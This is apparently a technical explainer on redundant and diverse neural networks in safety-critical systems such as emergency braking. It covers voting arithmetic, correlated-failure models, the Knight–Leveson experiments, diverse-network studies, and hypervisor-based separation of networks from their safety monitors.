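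If either of two networks can trigger the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both networks do, but a false alarm from either is enough to stop it. If both must agree, the figures are reversed. With three networks, the system can follow the majority. If each is wrong with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability

3p² × (1 − p) + p³.

| Arrangement | Missed pedestrians | False alarms |
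|---|---|---|
| One network | 1% | 1% |
| Two networks, either can brake | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two networks, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three networks, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting misses fewer pedestrians and raises fewer false alarms than a single network. Compared with letting either of two networks brake, it misses three times as many pedestrians but raises about 1/67 as many false alarms.

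The right choice depends on which error is more dangerous. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a plant protection system with two separate channels, either of which can order a shutdown. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its two programs disagree, so either program can stop the train. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap control disconnects if its two programs differ by too much for too long, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely. These systems have a safe response to disagreement, but emergency braking does not, because both braking and not braking can kill.

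Object detectors add a complication, because the system must first work out which boxes refer to the same object, usually by measuring how much they overlap. Suppose two networks detect the same person and draw boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 high, one shifted 15 pixels to the right. The boxes share 45% of the area they cover together. If the system requires 50% to match two boxes, it treats them as separate objects with one vote each, and a rule that both networks must agree discards two correct detections.

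Labels can cause the same problem. The software described in Roboflow's *Detections Consensus* lets engineers choose whether boxes must have the same label to count as a match. If they must, one network's cyclist box and another's pedestrian box do not match, although the car should brake for either.

### Why hard inputs spoil the calculation

The figure of 0.03% for three networks assumes that their failures are independent across all inputs. Suppose instead that 2% of inputs are hard, such as people in dark clothes at night, and that each network fails on 40% of them. For its average failure rate to stay at 1%, each network must fail on about 0.2% of the other inputs. On any particular input, the networks still fail independently.

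On a hard input, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

Hard inputs make up 2% of all inputs, and the majority vote is wrong on 35.2% of them, so they produce errors on about 0.7% of all inputs (0.02 × 0.352). Easy inputs add only about 0.001%. Voting therefore removes 30% of the errors, compared with 97% if the networks failed independently. Five networks would lower the error rate only to about 0.63%.

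If each network failed on 60% of the hard inputs, voting would increase the failure rate. The majority of three networks would be wrong on 65% of those inputs, and each additional pair of networks would raise that percentage.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general result in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the versions of a program that developers might write for one specification, and defined the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the proportion of these versions that fail on it. For neural networks, the corresponding population is every network that a team could obtain by repeating its training process.

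If a team picks two versions independently and at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E stands for the average and Var(θ) is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The squared average is the figure that independence would predict. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically all inputs are equally difficult.

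In the example, E[θ²] is 0.02 × 0.4² plus a tiny contribution from the easy inputs, or about 0.0032. The squared average is 0.0001, and the variance accounts for the other 0.0031. Two networks therefore fail together on 0.32% of inputs, instead of the 0.01% expected if failures were independent, even if their development teams never communicate. When one network fails, the other also fails 32% of the time instead of 1%, because the input is probably a hard one.

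Shared failures can reduce the gain from redundancy even when no input defeats close to half of the versions. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of versions that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, with no input defeating more than 10% of them. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but in their model it takes 17 versions.

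### Making the versions different on purpose

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

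Suppose that half of the hard inputs are night scenes and the other half have glare. If A fails on 80% of the night scenes and never in glare, and B does the reverse, each still fails on 1% of all inputs, but both fail together on only about 0.0004%.

An imperfect division also helps. If A fails on 70% of the night scenes and 10% of the glare scenes, and B does the reverse, they fail together on 0.14% of inputs. The covariance is now positive, but the joint failure rate is less than half the 0.32% for two networks built by the same method.

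Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real system. They also warned that a different method may produce less reliable versions, which can outweigh the benefit of diversity. With two-out-of-three voting, using different methods can make the system less reliable than a single network, even if the methods are equally reliable. Suppose darkness, glare and rain are equally common, and network A always fails in darkness and glare, B in glare and rain, and C in darkness and rain. Each network is wrong in two thirds of these scenes, but the majority vote is wrong in all of them.

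Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, caution engineers against mistaking independent development for design diversity. This mistake is easy to make with deep learning because designers don't directly choose which inputs a network handles poorly. Those inputs depend on its architecture, training data and optimisation. A team can vary these, but it has to test whether the resulting networks fail on different images.

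### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used different tests for each program to avoid filtering out shared faults. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

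Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on only about 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and two inputs made eight programs fail at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which requires only 2.33 standard deviations.

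Some students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Other programs checked whether three points lie on a line but overlooked one of the possible arrangements. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

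Redundancy did improve average reliability in the experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the groups would have failed on only about 1 in a million. However, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

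### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose this kind of redundancy for software, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those the critics had published from their own experiments. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently. The critics had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input.

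The strongest evidence in the reply is a later NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. It used a development method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. The results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently, although voting among three programs cut the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the majority makes the same error. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which a majority failed, because a system that gives no answer has also failed. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, two wrong answers are always the same. Redundant classifiers with many labels can give different wrong answers, and the system can then at least detect that there is no majority.

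Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they had tested only one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This was a smaller improvement than in 1986, though 68% of the groups of three never failed.

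Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted joint failures separately for the Pascal, Python and Rust programs and found 424 to 426 in each language. Nearly the same inputs must therefore have caused at least two programs in each language to fail. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had thought the specification was not to blame for the joint failures in their own experiment.

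*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with similar results. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if they had failed independently, and less than 30% if all three came from the same model. The study tested programs written by AI, so it did not measure how often two image networks miss the same pedestrian.

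### Giving the networks different images

A car can also take two pictures of the same scene, for example with cameras at different angles. Machida, in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, therefore distinguishes diversity of models from diversity of inputs. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that models 1 and 2 fail, with f₁ no larger than f₂. Machida describes the overlap of their errors with two numbers:

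- α is the share of the inputs defeating model 1 that also defeat model 2.
- β is the probability that model 1 fails on a second image of a scene after failing on the first.

In these models, the system fails only when both outputs are wrong. The probability of this is

- α × f₁ for two models that receive the same image,
- β × f₁ for one model that receives two images, and
- f₁ × [βα + (1 − β) × (f₂ − αf₁) / (1 − f₁)] for two models that each receive their own image.

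The bracket in the last formula is the probability that model 2 fails on its image, given that model 1 has failed on the other image. With probability β, model 1 would also have failed on model 2's image, and model 2 then fails with probability α. Otherwise, model 2 fails only if its image is one that causes only model 2 to fail.

Suppose each model fails on 20% of images, α is 0.5 and β is 0.4. With two models and one image, the system fails on 10% of scenes. With one model and two images, it fails on 8%, and with two of each, it fails on 5.5%. If failures were independent, the rate would be 4%.

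Using both kinds of diversity can be worse than using only one. If α were 0, two models given the same image would never fail together. Given separate images, they would fail together on 3% of scenes, because each model could fail on its own image.

The formula for two models and two images is probably too optimistic. If model 1 would have handled the second image correctly, Machida assumes that model 2 is as likely to fail on it as on an average image of that kind. But if the road is dark, it is dark in both images, so model 2 is probably more likely to fail than the formula assumes. The formulas also suit missed detections better than false alarms, because if either model can trigger the brakes, one false alarm is enough to stop the car.

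β can vary widely. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight ran the 1986 programs on slightly altered versions of inputs on which they had failed. The probability of another failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault.

### What a team has to measure

To use Eckhardt and Lee's formula directly, a team would need to develop and run many versions to learn how difficult each input is. *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* (Machida, 2021) acknowledges that engineers cannot obtain the models' full sets of error inputs or the distribution of inputs. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands do not necessarily make a system that fails once in a million. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that a team must measure the dependence between versions' failures instead of assuming it.

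A team can count the joint errors of two finished networks by running both on the same labelled scenes. In 100,000 encounters with pedestrians, two networks that each miss 1% would both miss about 10 if their errors were independent, and about 320 in the example with hard inputs. The team has to count joint false alarms separately, because each arrangement affects misses and false alarms differently. It should also count whole encounters instead of single images.

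The result holds only for the mix of scenes in the test. If 4% of inputs were hard instead of 2%, joint misses would roughly double. A system that uses two images also needs an estimate of β from image pairs taken the same way the car will take them. If the networks choose among many labels, the team must also record how often their wrong answers agree.

Redundant networks need to be measured again after retraining. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make software versions individually more reliable but less diverse. The same could happen if a team added the same difficult images to both networks' training data.

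Direct measurement works only for modest reliability targets. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a team needs about 4,600 demands without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands. For one failure in a million, the same calculation gives 4.6 million demands. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires. A team therefore cannot show that a pair of networks meets such a target by testing each one to a modest level and multiplying their failure rates.

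## What do experiments with several different networks show?

Since about 2019, researchers have trained sets of image networks and counted how often the networks fail on the same pictures. The benefit of using several networks depends on which aspects of them differ and on whether the extra networks correct errors or only detect them.

### Different training runs and training data

The easiest way to get a second network is to train the same design again. Training usually starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so each run produces a network with slightly different errors. Proenza, González and Arguimbau (2019), in *First exploration of the potential of diverse training and voting*, tried this with a small network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A single network made 74 errors on average. A majority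 vote among three reduced this to 66, and adding up their confidence scores instead reduced it to 64. If the three had failed independently, two or more would have been wrong on only about 2 of the 10,000 test images.

Training each network on a random third of the images made voting more effective, cutting the average from about 125 errors to 105. But one network trained on all the images still did better, with 74 errors.

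Developers can also train networks to differ. Rosales and colleagues trained three networks with the same architecture and penalised similar predictions, but this did not make the group better at classifying damaged images. Rewarding the accuracy of each network and of the group as a whole helped with three of the four kinds of damage.

### Different architectures and learning methods

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compared a convolutional network, the usual type for images, with two older methods, a random forest and a support vector machine. On the MNIST digits, the network made 109 errors and the random forest made 293. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3 images, but both were wrong on 82.

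Machida also compared three network architectures on the digits and repeated the experiments on Belgian traffic signs. The table is calculated from the published error counts.

| Test | Errors of the best version | Two or more versions wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 digits, three learning methods | 109 | 193 | 66 |
| 10,000 digits, three network architectures | 89 | 90 | 29 |
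| 2,520 traffic signs, three learning methods | 130 | 230 | 86 |

A majority vote would not have beaten the best version in any of these tests. With the three learning methods on digits, it could correct the network only on the 20 images where the network alone was wrong. On another 104 images, the network was right and both other methods were wrong, so the vote could overrule a correct answer. Voting improves on the best version only if it corrects more of that version's errors than it overrules correct answers, which is hard when one version is much better than the others.

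Another early study, *NV-DNN* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), varied the training process, the architecture and the training data. Gao, Wen and Machida report in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) that this improved fault tolerance. In their own experiment, they trained three architectures on German traffic signs and tested them on about 6,300 images. The best network made 118 errors and a majority vote made 134, partly because the system used the weakest network's answer whenever all three disagreed. They then added up the networks' confidence scores, giving more weight to networks that had made fewer dangerous mistakes, such as reading a speed limit of 30 as 80. This reduced the errors to 101, and the most dangerous ones from 17 to 11.

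Rosales and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, using all 364 possible groups of three from 14 networks. Majority voting usually made a group less accurate than its best member, while averaging the outputs worked better. Averaging lets one high-confidence output outweigh two low-confidence ones. The groups that disagreed most tended to gain least, probably because weak networks often disagree with good ones.

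A vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, lost less accuracy on damaged images than a large convolutional network with three times as many weights. When lines obscured the images, the transformer fell from 81% to 55% accuracy and the convolutional network from 83% to 52%. This makes transformers attractive to pair with convolutional networks, but it does not show that the two fail on different images.

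In the newest measurements, from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran seven object detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA. They scored them by mean average precision, which falls with both missed objects and false detections and has a maximum of 1. The best detector scored 0.588. A group of four scored 0.609 when the system accepted any object that at least two of them detected. Adding a fifth detector, the weakest of the group, and requiring three to agree instead of two lowered the score to 0.559.

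Nagao and Machida also measured how much the detectors' errors overlapped. Two detectors from the YOLO family, which have similar architectures, were both wrong on about 15% of the objects and false detections in an average image. For the best pair, FCOS and SSD, the figure was 7%. However, SSD and the oldest YOLO model, which have different architectures, shared more errors than any other pair.

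### Networks with a common origin

Many teams now fine-tune a network that someone else pretrained on a large dataset. Two such networks may inherit the same weaknesses. In an extreme case, Rosales and colleagues took 11 networks of different shapes from one large network, so that they shared weights. Combining them in groups of three improved accuracy by less than 0.04%.

*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), which covers images, text and tables, found positive correlations between the errors of different models on the same data. It also found that the error rates of several fine-tuned foundation models (large pretrained models meant for many tasks) followed similar trends across datasets. Because that comparison uses overall error rates, it does not show how often two fine-tuned networks fail on the same image.

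In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large set of test results and 60% in another. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, so choosing better models can make their errors more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from three developers on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar architectures and similar fine-tuning as possible causes, but does not separate their effects.

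Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model, even when many models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

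These figures do not apply directly to pedestrian detectors, which have different training data and tasks. None of the studies isolates the effect of shared pretraining on image networks. A team that builds two detectors from one foundation model has little basis for assuming their errors are independent.

### Different images of the same scene

A system can also give one network several versions of an image. Machida shifted the digits by two pixels, rotated them by 20 degrees or added noise. The network had misclassified 109 of the unaltered digits, and it misclassified 64% of these again after the shift, 70% after the rotation and 85% with noise. These percentages estimate β, the chance of a repeated failure in Machida's model of diverse inputs. The altered images also caused new errors, and the network misclassified 691 of the rotated digits.

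The results for stop signs were worse. The network misclassified 3 of 45 in the original images and the same 3 in every altered version, so the altered images corrected none of the errors. It classified only 13 signs correctly in all four versions, which means the altered images produced disagreements about 29 signs that it had originally recognised.

Extra cameras should provide more new information than altered copies. Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras on the simulated car, up to 60 centimetres from the centre, and ran the same detector on each. The share of errors common to all cameras fell from 19% with one camera to 10% with five, but the score after a majority vote fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The test put the outer cameras at a disadvantage because the researchers compared every camera's boxes with the objects' positions as seen from the centre, and those positions look different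 from the side. A real system would first have to convert the detections to a common coordinate system.

### Different sensors

There is stronger reason to expect different failures when sensors work on different physical principles. Darkness affects an ordinary camera but not LiDAR, which supplies its own light. *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* (Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén) applies this idea to a system that helps pilots land in poor visibility. Infrared cameras may not detect LED lamps, which a low-light camera probably shows better. The paper therefore proposes one network for runway surfaces and markings, relying mainly on infrared, and another for lights, relying mainly on the low-light camera.

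The two networks do different jobs, but either can be enough because the landing rules say a pilot may continue the descent after identifying only suitable lights, or only the runway surface and markings. The system also compares each detection with a stored map of the airport, which does not depend on a network. Forsberg and colleagues have not validated the design. They think a similar gain from using two differently trained networks for the same job is hard to measure except through validation tests.

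Different sensors can still fail together. Heavy fog weakens both cameras and LiDAR. If the training labels for both sensors come from the same annotated scenes, a type of pedestrian the annotators overlook is missing from both sets. The software that combines the sensors' outputs also relies on their exact positions and timing, and an error in either affects the combined result even if both networks are right.

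A recent proposal for cars shows how easily a design can lose the independence of its redundant parts. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer with a separate encoder for each type of sensor data. Each encoder turns raw data into internal features, which the transformer combines in a shared representation. If one sensor fails, the remaining encoders should keep the system working. Kirchner and colleagues compare the encoders to the independent redundant subsystems of ISO 26262, and the combination step to hardware that monitors and votes on their outputs.

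The paper contains no experiments and leaves measuring independence to future work. The implementation it outlines merges the sensor data early. It projects the LiDAR points onto the camera image, fills in the gaps, combines the result with the camera image, and processes the combined data with a single vision transformer. An error in the projection or the transformer would therefore affect the data from both sensors. The paper also mentions depth maps estimated from a single camera as an input, but these depend on the same camera image.

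The combination step also differs from a vote. A voter can discard an output that disagrees with the others, but a transformer mixes the features according to learned weights, and nothing guarantees that those weights will exclude a faulty encoder's features. To support the comparison with redundant subsystems, a team would have to disable or corrupt one encoder at a time and measure the effect. It would also have to count how often the branches miss the same objects in the same weather.

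### Disagreement as a warning

When two networks give one image different labels, at least one of them must be wrong. The system can reject the answer without knowing which one, so Machida recommends diverse networks mainly for detecting errors. In the digit experiment, all three architectures were right on 9,766 images and all three were wrong on 29. A system that answered only when they agreed would make at most 29 errors, compared with 89 for the best network, and would leave about 2% of the images unanswered. A majority vote among the same networks brought no improvement.

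Agreement is much weaker evidence, because networks that share an error can agree on the wrong answer. In the earlier example with hard inputs, the second network repeated 32% of the first one's misses, and comparing the two would reveal none of them.

In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida in 2024 tested a voting system that combined a vision transformer with convolutional networks and refused to answer when it found no majority. They tested it on 10,000 small photographs in 100 classes from CIFAR-100. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues used three classifiers in turn on German traffic signs. They gave each one a separate network to predict whether the classifier's answer would be right. If the predicted probability of a right answer was 0.9 or less,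 the system passed the image to the next classifier, or refused to answer if none was left.

| System | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, transformer alone | 91.75% | 8.25% | – |
| CIFAR-100, three networks | 89.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-100, four networks | 85.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| Traffic signs, one classifier | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
| Traffic signs, three classifiers | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |

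Afrin and Machida report a "reliability" of 93.4% for the three networks and 95.5% for the four. These figures cannot be shares of all images, because 95.5% and the four networks' refusal rate add up to more than 100%. The table therefore treats them as shares of the answered images. On that reading, the groups gave fewer wrong answers than the transformer alone, but also fewer right ones. When the same three networks had to answer every image, with the transformer deciding whenever the other two disagreed, they scored 91.65%, slightly less than the transformer alone, so the reduction in wrong answers came from refusing to answer some images.

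In the traffic sign experiment, the refusals were mostly justified, since the first classifier would have been wrong on 73% of the refused images. When the system had to classify every image, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 67.3%, so the specialised classifiers also helped a little. But the classifiers were very small. Gao and colleagues' best network reached 98% on signs from the same collection without refusing any, so the large reduction in errors is weak evidence of how much refusal would help a good network.

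### Driving with a faulty network

Withholding a result when networks disagree helps only if the car then responds safely. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues tested combined networks on a car driving in the CARLA simulator in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024). They used three sizes of the YOLOv5 detector and damaged some of them by changing weights at random. A detection counted only if a majority of the networks reported it with the same label and closely matching boxes. If there was no majority, the car kept its speed and direction.

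| Networks in use | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One intact | 0 of 10 |
| One damaged | 9 of 10 |
| One intact, one damaged | 6–7 of 10 |
| Two intact, one damaged | 0 of 10 |
| One intact, two damaged | 5–7 of 10 |
| Three damaged | 8 of 10 |

Two intact networks reliably outvoted a damaged one. When one intact and one damaged network disagreed, the car received no new information and continued towards the vehicle in front. In the runs with a collision, the collision happened earlier on average than with a damaged network alone. Braking or switching to a simple fallback after a disagreement might have prevented some of the collisions, but the experiment did not test this.

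The tests provide good evidence that voting can compensate for one damaged network. They provide little evidence about errors that intact networks share, because the intact networks never caused a collision, even alone. All runs also used one short, single-lane route, which included no pedestrian or vehicle that all three YOLOv5 models overlooked.

### Images that fool several networks

Attackers can create shared errors on purpose. An adversarial image contains small changes calculated to make a network fail, as in the school bus example. Such an image often fools other networks too, including some with a different architecture. Diversity therefore protects less against these attacks than it would if each network needed its own adversarial image.

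Gao and colleagues tested two attacks on their three traffic sign networks. A simple attack that changes the image in a single step lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A stronger attack that refines its changes over ten steps lowered accuracy from 94–98% to 47–57%. They report that combining the networks made recognition significantly more robust.

Majority voting offers limited protection against an attack this strong. At the measured accuracies, at least two of the three networks would be right on only about 55% of the images, even if their errors were independent. Disagreement between the networks might still reveal many of the attacked images, unless the attacker chooses changes that make all the networks give the same wrong answer.

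### Computing time and power

Afrin and Machida measured how much processing time the extra networks add on a desktop graphics processor. For CIFAR-100, the transformer alone took 8.3 milliseconds per image. A majority vote among the transformer and two convolutional networks took 19.2 milliseconds, and a vote among four networks took 23.5. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 15 centimetres in the 11 milliseconds added by the group of three.

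Running the two faster networks first and calling the transformer only if they disagreed reduced the average time to 11.3 milliseconds. The answers are the same as with a full vote, since a third network cannot overturn two that agree. However, the system still has to run all three networks on difficult images, and a safety engineer has to plan for the longest delay. SMIRK's detector took up to 52 milliseconds per image, so three such networks running one after another could need 156 milliseconds, well above SMIRK's limit of 100.

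Running the networks in parallel shortens the delay but requires more hardware and electrical power. Forsberg and colleagues therefore consider groups of networks difficult to implement on aircraft hardware. The extra hardware and power are easier to justify for a second network that detects many of the first one's errors than for a third that mostly repeats those errors.

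## How are the network, the cage and the spare components kept independent on one computer?

To save money and power, engineers often run the network and its cage on the same computer. The network can then disable the cage even when its own answers are all correct. The network usually runs on a large operating system such as Linux, with software frameworks not developed to safety standards, and a crash there can stop the cage too. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the network's arithmetic, are fast on average but sometimes much slower, and the network's heavy memory traffic can delay other programs.

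ISO 26262 therefore requires freedom from interference between components of different integrity levels that share a computer. This means that a failure of one component cannot spread to another and make it violate a safety requirement. Without it, the team must develop all of them to the highest level among them, which is hardly possible for a deep network. Interference can take three forms:

- In memory, one component overwrites another's data, such as the threshold at which the monitor intervenes.
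- In time, one component uses so much of a shared resource that another finishes too late.
- In communication, a message arrives late, corrupted or not at all, or an old message arrives again and looks new.

Interference in time is easy to overlook because the cage can finish late even when its own program is correct. Suppose a monitor has to finish within 2 milliseconds and normally takes 0.5, including 0.4 waiting for memory. If the network's traffic makes those waits five times longer, the monitor takes 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.1 milliseconds and misses its deadline.

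Freedom from interference is only half of the independence that ASIL decomposition demands, because the team must also rule out common-cause failures.

### Two domains under a hypervisor

*A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning* (Biondi, Nesti and colleagues) proposes separating the components with a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides it among several operating systems. One domain runs Linux and the networks, and the other runs a small real-time operating system with the monitor and a simple controller. Only this second, critical domain can reach the actuators, so every command from the networks has to pass through it.

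Cameras and GPUs belong to the Linux domain because their drivers are often available only for large operating systems. The monitor therefore relies mainly on simpler sensors and the networks' outputs. It also contains a watchdog, a timer that switches control to the simple controller if the networks' command is late or missing. The hypervisor separately checks for crashes and cyberattacks.

The Linux domain can run several different networks, and the critical domain then votes on their outputs. The Linux domain can also run a simulator that predicts the effects of the networks' commands. An early warning from the simulator may let the simple controller keep the machine working instead of stopping it. But the simulator can crash along with Linux, so the system's safety cannot depend on it.

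Under this design, a team has to certify only the hypervisor and the critical domain. Biondi and colleagues reported no experiments, and they thought the monitor was probably the hardest part to design.

### Experiments with a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built two systems of this kind, each on a single chip. Their hypervisor gives each domain its own processor cores and memory areas. It also divides up the cache, a small, fast memory that the cores share, and reserves part of the memory bandwidth for each domain.

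The first system balances a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The protected domain reads the sensors and sends the angles and speeds to Linux, where a small network calculates a motor command. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checks that a fresh command has arrived and calculates an instability index

I = xᵀPx,

where x lists the angles and speeds, measured from the balanced position, and the matrix P describes an estimate of the region from which the simple controller can recover. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of that region. The monitor switches to the simple controller at 1 and returns control to the network below 0.1.

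In the reported test, the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which restored the balance, and the network then took over again. Calculating the index took at most 0.4 microseconds, and the switching logic took at most 3.1 microseconds. Since the monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control program every 4, a switch should take effect within about 6 milliseconds.

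The network's timing was much less predictable. Over 10,000 samples, the time to get a command from Linux ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest command barely met the 4-millisecond limit, even though the network had only 769 parameters. A larger network would probably need a faster processor or a longer control period; otherwise, the watchdog would often hand control to the simple controller.

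The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 metres long. The two domains exchange data through two one-way buffers, so Linux can read the distances that the protected domain sends but cannot overwrite them. The protected domain uses LiDAR to limit the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when the obstacle is closer. If the obstacle is closer still, the protected domain stops the rover, and a person must approve a restart.

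The researchers tested this cage in three ways:

- They commanded nearly the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second towards a wall or obstacle, and used the results to confirm that the braking distances were sufficient.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The cage ordered a stop within one LiDAR period of 100 milliseconds, in which the rover travels 10 centimetres at its normal top speed of 1 metre per second.
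- They simulated a cyberattack by doubling the network's output. The rover swerved more, and the cage reduced its speed several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

Nesti and colleagues report no runs with the fallback switched off, so the experiments do not show how many falls or collisions it prevented. The experiments provide better evidence for the cage's switching and speed limits than for the separation. None of the reported tests crashed Linux or deliberately overloaded the memory, and the simulated attack changed one number but included no attempt to break out of its domain. Independent testing is also desirable because three of the seven authors hold shares in the company that makes the hypervisor.

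The separation also complicates the system. Each device must belong to one domain, and the team needed several rounds to divide up the rover's ports and cores. The rover's protected domain would be much harder to certify because it ran a reduced version of Linux instead of a small real-time system.

### What identical copies can reveal

Separation keeps a fault from spreading, but the system must still detect faults within the network's own computation. Some of these faults have much larger effects than others. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the least significant bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the most significant bit of its exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can corrupt everything the network calculates from it.

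Running two identical copies of the network and comparing their outputs can reveal such a fault if it affects only one copy. Each copy needs its own weights in memory, because a flipped bit in shared weights corrupts both. The comparison does not show which copy is right, so the system must either enter a safe state or run a third copy and follow the majority.

Identical copies of a network do not help when the network gets a hard image wrong, because every copy gives the same wrong answer and comparing them shows no difference. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the Australian national science agency's catalogue of design patterns, recommends identical components for AI whose decisions are highly uncertain. That advice is misleading if the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the hardware.

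Against random hardware faults, a second copy can help enormously. Saxena (2021) compares two computers, each with failure rate λ, with a single computer whose failure rate is 2λ/3. If the pair keeps working until both have failed, both systems have the same mean time to failure, 3/(2λ). But their risk on a short trip is very different. With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and a trip of 10 hours, the pair fails with a probability of about

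(λt)² = (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸,

while the single computer fails with a probability of about 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 7,000 times as high. The calculation assumes that both computers work at the start and fail independently. If just 1% of each computer's faults also disabled the other, shared faults alone would add about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the pair's original risk.

### Running two copies on one graphics processor

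Shared faults are a particular problem when both copies run on the same GPU. Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues point out in *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* that the second copy may use the same broken arithmetic unit as the first and make the same error. Even if the copies use separate units, a brief voltage drop can disturb both at the same step.

One method duplicates the input data and processes each copy on a different group of GPU units, starting at slightly different times. A separate microcontroller, which checks its own calculations by running them on two cores, then compares the results. It has to tolerate small differences because the GPU may add numbers in a different order for each copy, which can change the rounding.

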